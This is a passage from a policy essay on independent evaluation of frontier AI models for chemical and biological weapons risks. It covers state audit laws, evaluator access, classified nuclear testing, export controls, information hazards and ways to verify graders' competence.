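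California regulates auditors instead. The governor signed AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, and it requires AI auditors to register from January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The audits it covers examine the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so an auditor might never question a model about chemistry or biology. The people on an audit must together have "any specialized expertise necessary for the subject matter", which could include chemistry or biology, though the law mentions neither. Licensed accountants satisfy this requirement if they follow their own profession's standards, which also require competence. Registration does not test auditors' knowledge, and the state must publish a statement that it does not endorse registered auditors.

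AB 1405 also bars most auditors from judging their own work. The rule is sensible, but it could cause difficulties in a field as small as biosecurity. SecureBio, for example, might have to refuse to audit controls that depend on tests it built for the same developer.

The governor signed a companion law, SB 813, on the same day, according to CIO Dive. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill as it stood in July, describes a seven-member commission that would write the standards for audits. It would include two people from AI businesses, an academic who studies AI safety, representatives of workers and civil society, the head of the state accountancy board and the Attorney General. No seat is reserved for a chemist, biologist or doctor, but the commission could consult universities and government agencies, so its standards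 might still require such expertise.

Illinois has gone further and made audits compulsory. From January 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must pay for an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

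The Illinois law, SB 315, defines several "catastrophic risks". One is that a model gives expert-level help in creating a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and so contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A chemical attack like the one in Tokyo would probably count if a model had given such help.

The auditor must have expertise in the safety of advanced AI models, but not in weapons. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, experience of employing or contracting people with that expertise counts towards the requirement, so an accounting firm could presumably qualify by hiring them. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following the developer's own published framework. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, an earlier version of the law, requires that framework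 to cover the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If a developer promised in its framework that three chemists would rate each model, the auditor could confirm that three had done so without checking whether three were enough or whether their ratings were right.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company could choose an auditor with no knowledge of chemistry or biology without breaking the law.

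| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Expertise required | Chemical or biological competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, published in July 2025 | The risk tested, and testing AI models | CBRN as a whole, neither field separately |
| California, AB 1405 | Law, with compulsory registration from January 2029 | Whatever the audit needs | Only if the subject of the audit calls for it |
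| Illinois, SB 315 | Law, in force from January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | Safety of advanced AI models | Not named |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | No known requirement | No known requirement |

### Time, access and embedded evaluators

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that external evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which makes their tests less rigorous. They object that the EU code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice.

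In the code's examples, evaluators should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to its written reasoning and earlier test results. The code also gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most tests. METR had ten for its tests of Claude Opus 5.5, though those tests did not concern weapons. Charnock and colleagues are right that the wording leaves the developer a lot of discretion, because the developer can argue that a particular kind of access was not appropriate.

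The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a stronger arrangement that Anthropic proposed in June 2026. The law would require a developer to give an independent evaluator its unredacted risk report and system cards, access to its most capable models, and reasonable answers to the evaluator's questions. The evaluator would then publish a review of the risk report, including whether the developer had left out anything important. It could also publish its concerns, as long as it kept confidential information secret. In an essay the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory tests by qualified third parties in four areas, which include biological weapons but not chemical weapons.

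In September Amodei published another essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that outside evaluators be embedded in AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. It is not publicly clear whether any evaluators have started work under these pledges or whether they would cover chemical or biological risks.

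Embedded evaluators would have more time than those who see a model only shortly before release, and could watch how the company makes decisions. But they might become less independent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at nuclear power plants, limits how long each stays at one plant for this reason. Its inspectors are also its own employees, whereas an embedded evaluator may depend on the company for access or pay.

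Government institutes have tested models by agreement with developers. In August 2024 the American institute now called CAISI signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to new models before release. That November, it and its British counterpart published the results of a joint test of a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test covered biology, computer security, software development and safeguards, but had no separate category for chemistry. The British institute had tested models on both biology and chemistry earlier that year, and reported that several answered more than 600 questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. It kept the questions private and did not name the models, so outsiders could not check the result or tell whose models it had tested.

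### Nuclear secrets and biological publications

In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes information about how to design or make nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it, unless the government declassifies it. Other information is generally classified only if an official decides it should be. A developer therefore can't simply hire physicists to write a realistic test of nuclear weapons knowledge and publish the results.

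Anthropic has left nuclear and radiological testing of its models to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the American nuclear arsenal. In its 2025 system card for the Claude 4 models, Anthropic wrote that it ran no such tests itself and did not publish the agency's results. The NNSA gave the company only high-level measurements and guidance, so Anthropic did not see the full evidence about its own models.

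The agency has good reason to disclose so little, because even a grade can reveal classified information. If officials mark each of ten statements in a model's answer as true or false, a reader without a clearance learns which ones are true. A single pass or fail usually reveals much less, but it also tells the developer little about what to fix. Questions can be revealing too, since asking about an unusual material suggests that it matters. Classified tests therefore need a secure computer system, separate from the company's ordinary one.

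The partnership has still produced a tool that people without clearances can use. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier that detects worrying conversations about nuclear technology. Anthropic's staff built it from a list of warning signs that the NNSA had prepared in a form it could share. In an early test on artificial conversations, the classifier caught about 95% of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms. Doctors' guidance on Novichoks similarly lets people benefit from restricted knowledge without receiving all of it.

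Biology has no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act. Since 1985, American policy has left fundamental research unrestricted unless the government classifies it, and most research on pathogens appears in open journals. When a US advisory board became concerned about two bird flu studies in 2011, it could only recommend that the journals omit some details. Most of its members later supported publishing revised versions. Biologists without a security clearance can therefore write and grade most biology tests for AI models.

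Most chemistry is public, including much about the older chemical warfare agents, but governments kept fourth-generation agents secret for decades. A chemist without a clearance might mark a model's correct statement about a classified agent as an error.

### People cleared to see both sides

Hersman and Nelson argue that AI companies and the institutions that advise them lack the classified intelligence they need to understand threats from states and violent groups. They add that governments don't fully understand what the models can do and lack the companies' private data, including records of suspicious behaviour by users. They propose partnerships with "cross-cleared personnel", who would be allowed to see both the classified intelligence and the company data.

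The first half of Hersman and Nelson's argument fits Anthropic's statement that governments know more about possible attackers' plans. That knowledge could help evaluators decide which dangers to examine first. An analyst who could also see user data might notice that a series of odd questions matched what a known group was trying to do. Hersman and Nelson also suggest that companies have retreated from safety commitments partly because they lack classified data. They give no evidence for this, and competition is an obvious alternative explanation.

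Joint clearance would also have drawbacks. American security clearances normally go only to citizens and can take months to obtain, so the pool of experts would shrink. A cleared expert might also be unable to tell colleagues why an answer was dangerous. In Salisbury, the police officer trained in chemical incidents was free to explain his suspicion to the detective in charge. An evaluator who could say only that an answer was more dangerous than the developer thought would probably find it harder to persuade the developer to delay a release.

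Users also have reason to worry. Most conversations that a filter flags are legitimate, so a partnership that shared all of them would mainly give intelligence agencies information about innocent scientists. Company staff could first review the flagged conversations and pass on only the few that still looked serious. But they would lack the intelligence that might make an ordinary-looking conversation suspicious, so they would miss some serious cases.

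Most biological tests depend more on skill than on secret information. A security clearance would not have helped the virologists who took the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), for example. Cleared staff would be most useful for deciding which threats to test for and checking answers on the few subjects that are secret. Developers could use them for those tasks and leave the rest to a wider group.

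### When talking to a colleague counts as an export

Evaluators with no classified information can still face legal limits on what they share. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, explain that American export law covers information as well as goods. If an evaluator shares controlled information with a foreign colleague inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to the colleague's country, known as a "deemed export". An American who sends test results from Washington to a British colleague in California may need the government's permission. The rule does not apply to colleagues who are U.S. permanent residents.

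Two sets of regulations apply. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover technology with both civilian and military uses, including unpublished information on producing certain pathogens and toxins. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military technology, including biological agents designed or modified for military purposes.

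Both sets of regulations exempt information that is already public, and the EAR also exempt fundamental research. These exemptions cover much of biology, but generally not a company's confidential test results. A model trained entirely on public documents may combine them into something new, which could count as controlled information. So the most worrying answers, which evaluators most need to discuss, are among the most likely to be controlled.

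| | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues from close allies | Often no licence needed for members of the Australia Group | Permission needed, because the exemptions for Australia, Britain and Canada exclude biological agents |
| Colleagues from other countries | Usually a licence, with some exceptions, for example for work with governments on biodefence | Permission needed |
| Time for a first permission | Can take a month or more | Can take a month or more |
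| Permission for repeated sharing | Can last several years | Can last several years |

A single evaluation may need several permissions, because different people write the questions, run the test and read the results. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in four suitable experts is a foreign national whom the rules affect. If a developer chose six experts on merit alone, the chance of including at least one affected expert would be 1 − 0.75⁶, or about 82%. Even a modest share of foreign experts would therefore mean that the rules affect most panels.

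A developer could wait for a licence, exclude its foreign experts or risk breaking the law. Companies often have only weeks to evaluate a model, so Bloomfield and colleagues fear that they will exclude these experts or test less. They also point to a rule that forbids Americans anywhere in the world to do anything they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. They think this rule should not apply to an honest safety test, but without official guidance, a researcher who gets a model to give a dangerous answer might worry about prosecution.

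It is hard to say how often export law has weakened an evaluation. Bloomfield and colleagues do not describe a specific test that a company delayed or cut short. Their best evidence is OpenAI's October 2025 submission to the White House, which listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for a general permission covering CBRN tests. OpenAI would benefit from looser rules, but it knows its own difficulties better than outsiders do. Large companies can reduce the problem by obtaining licences that last several years, but these are less useful to a small evaluator that hires different specialists for each job.

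Export controls can also encourage testing. A developer may be responsible for an illegal export if its model gives controlled information to foreign users after release, so it has reason to test the model beforehand. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the controls, but with clear guidance, faster decisions and a narrow exception for approved organisations that screen their staff, keep records and work with people from low-risk countries. They want the same approach for chemical tests, which developers usually run at the same time. These proposals date from December 2025, and later guidance may have removed some of the difficulty.

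### Wider access without wider leaks

There are good reasons to restrict access even where no law requires it. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), an American non-profit organisation, warned in *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024) that some evaluations could themselves be information hazards. Detailed results may show misusers what to look for or how to get around a model's safeguards, and even a very specific definition of a dangerous capability can be revealing. EBRC recommended controlling access to detailed methods, test questions and results, while still allowing national and international cooperation. It also wanted developers to have time to fix a weakness before testers described it widely.

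If each person with access has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking something important in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 1% with ten people and nearly 10% with 100. Each extra person adds about the same risk, but someone from a field the panel already covers adds little benefit. Adding a few people from missing fields is therefore better than opening the tests to everyone with a relevant degree.

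Different people also need to see different material. A toxicologist who scores only doses and symptoms need not read the rest of a plan, and a statistician can check the scoring without seeing any questions. Splitting the material this way limits what a single leak could reveal. But it can also hide a danger that is clear only from the whole plan, so at least a few trusted people need to see everything.

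### What outsiders can check

If the decisive test is secret, outsiders can still check how the developer reached its conclusion, though they can't confirm that it was right. The developer can safely disclose the basic facts about graders that STREAM calls for, as well as which version of the model the graders tested and whether they were free to publish a disagreement.

The new laws provide only some of this. Illinois requires developers to publish a redacted audit report within 30 days of receiving it, as Levi and colleagues explain. California's AB 1405 generally requires auditors to describe gaps in their evidence and access in a report, but according to the text CalMatters reproduces, that report goes to the company that hired them, not the public. Anthropic's proposal would help readers of a redacted report more, because an independent evaluator would state publicly whether the redactions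 were appropriate and whether they mattered.

A developer could also prove that it had not changed its standard after seeing the results. Before the test, it would write down the questions and the result that would count as dangerous, then publish a cryptographic hash of the document, which is a short code computed from the text. Nobody can realistically reconstruct a long, unpredictable document from its hash, but changing even one word produces a different hash. A cleared reviewer could later read the document and confirm that it matched the published hash. This would not show that the standard was sensible.

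The graders' competence can also be tested. The OPCW already tests laboratories by sending them samples whose contents they don't know, and it approves only the laboratories that identify the chemicals reliably. The laboratory at Porton Down has to pass such tests to keep its approval. An independent body could mix answers it knows to be dangerous or harmless into the material that AI evaluators grade, and publish how many of those answers the evaluators graded correctly.

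Suppose a panel catches 18 of 20 dangerous answers and wrongly flags 3 of 60 harmless ones. Outsiders would learn, without seeing any of the answers, that it missed 10% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones. With only 20 dangerous answers, the true miss rate could be from about 1% to 32%, so the body would need to repeat the test. It would also need to know the right answers beforehand. This is possible for the known weapons that CB-1 covers, but much harder for CB-2, where even specialists may not recognise a correct answer.
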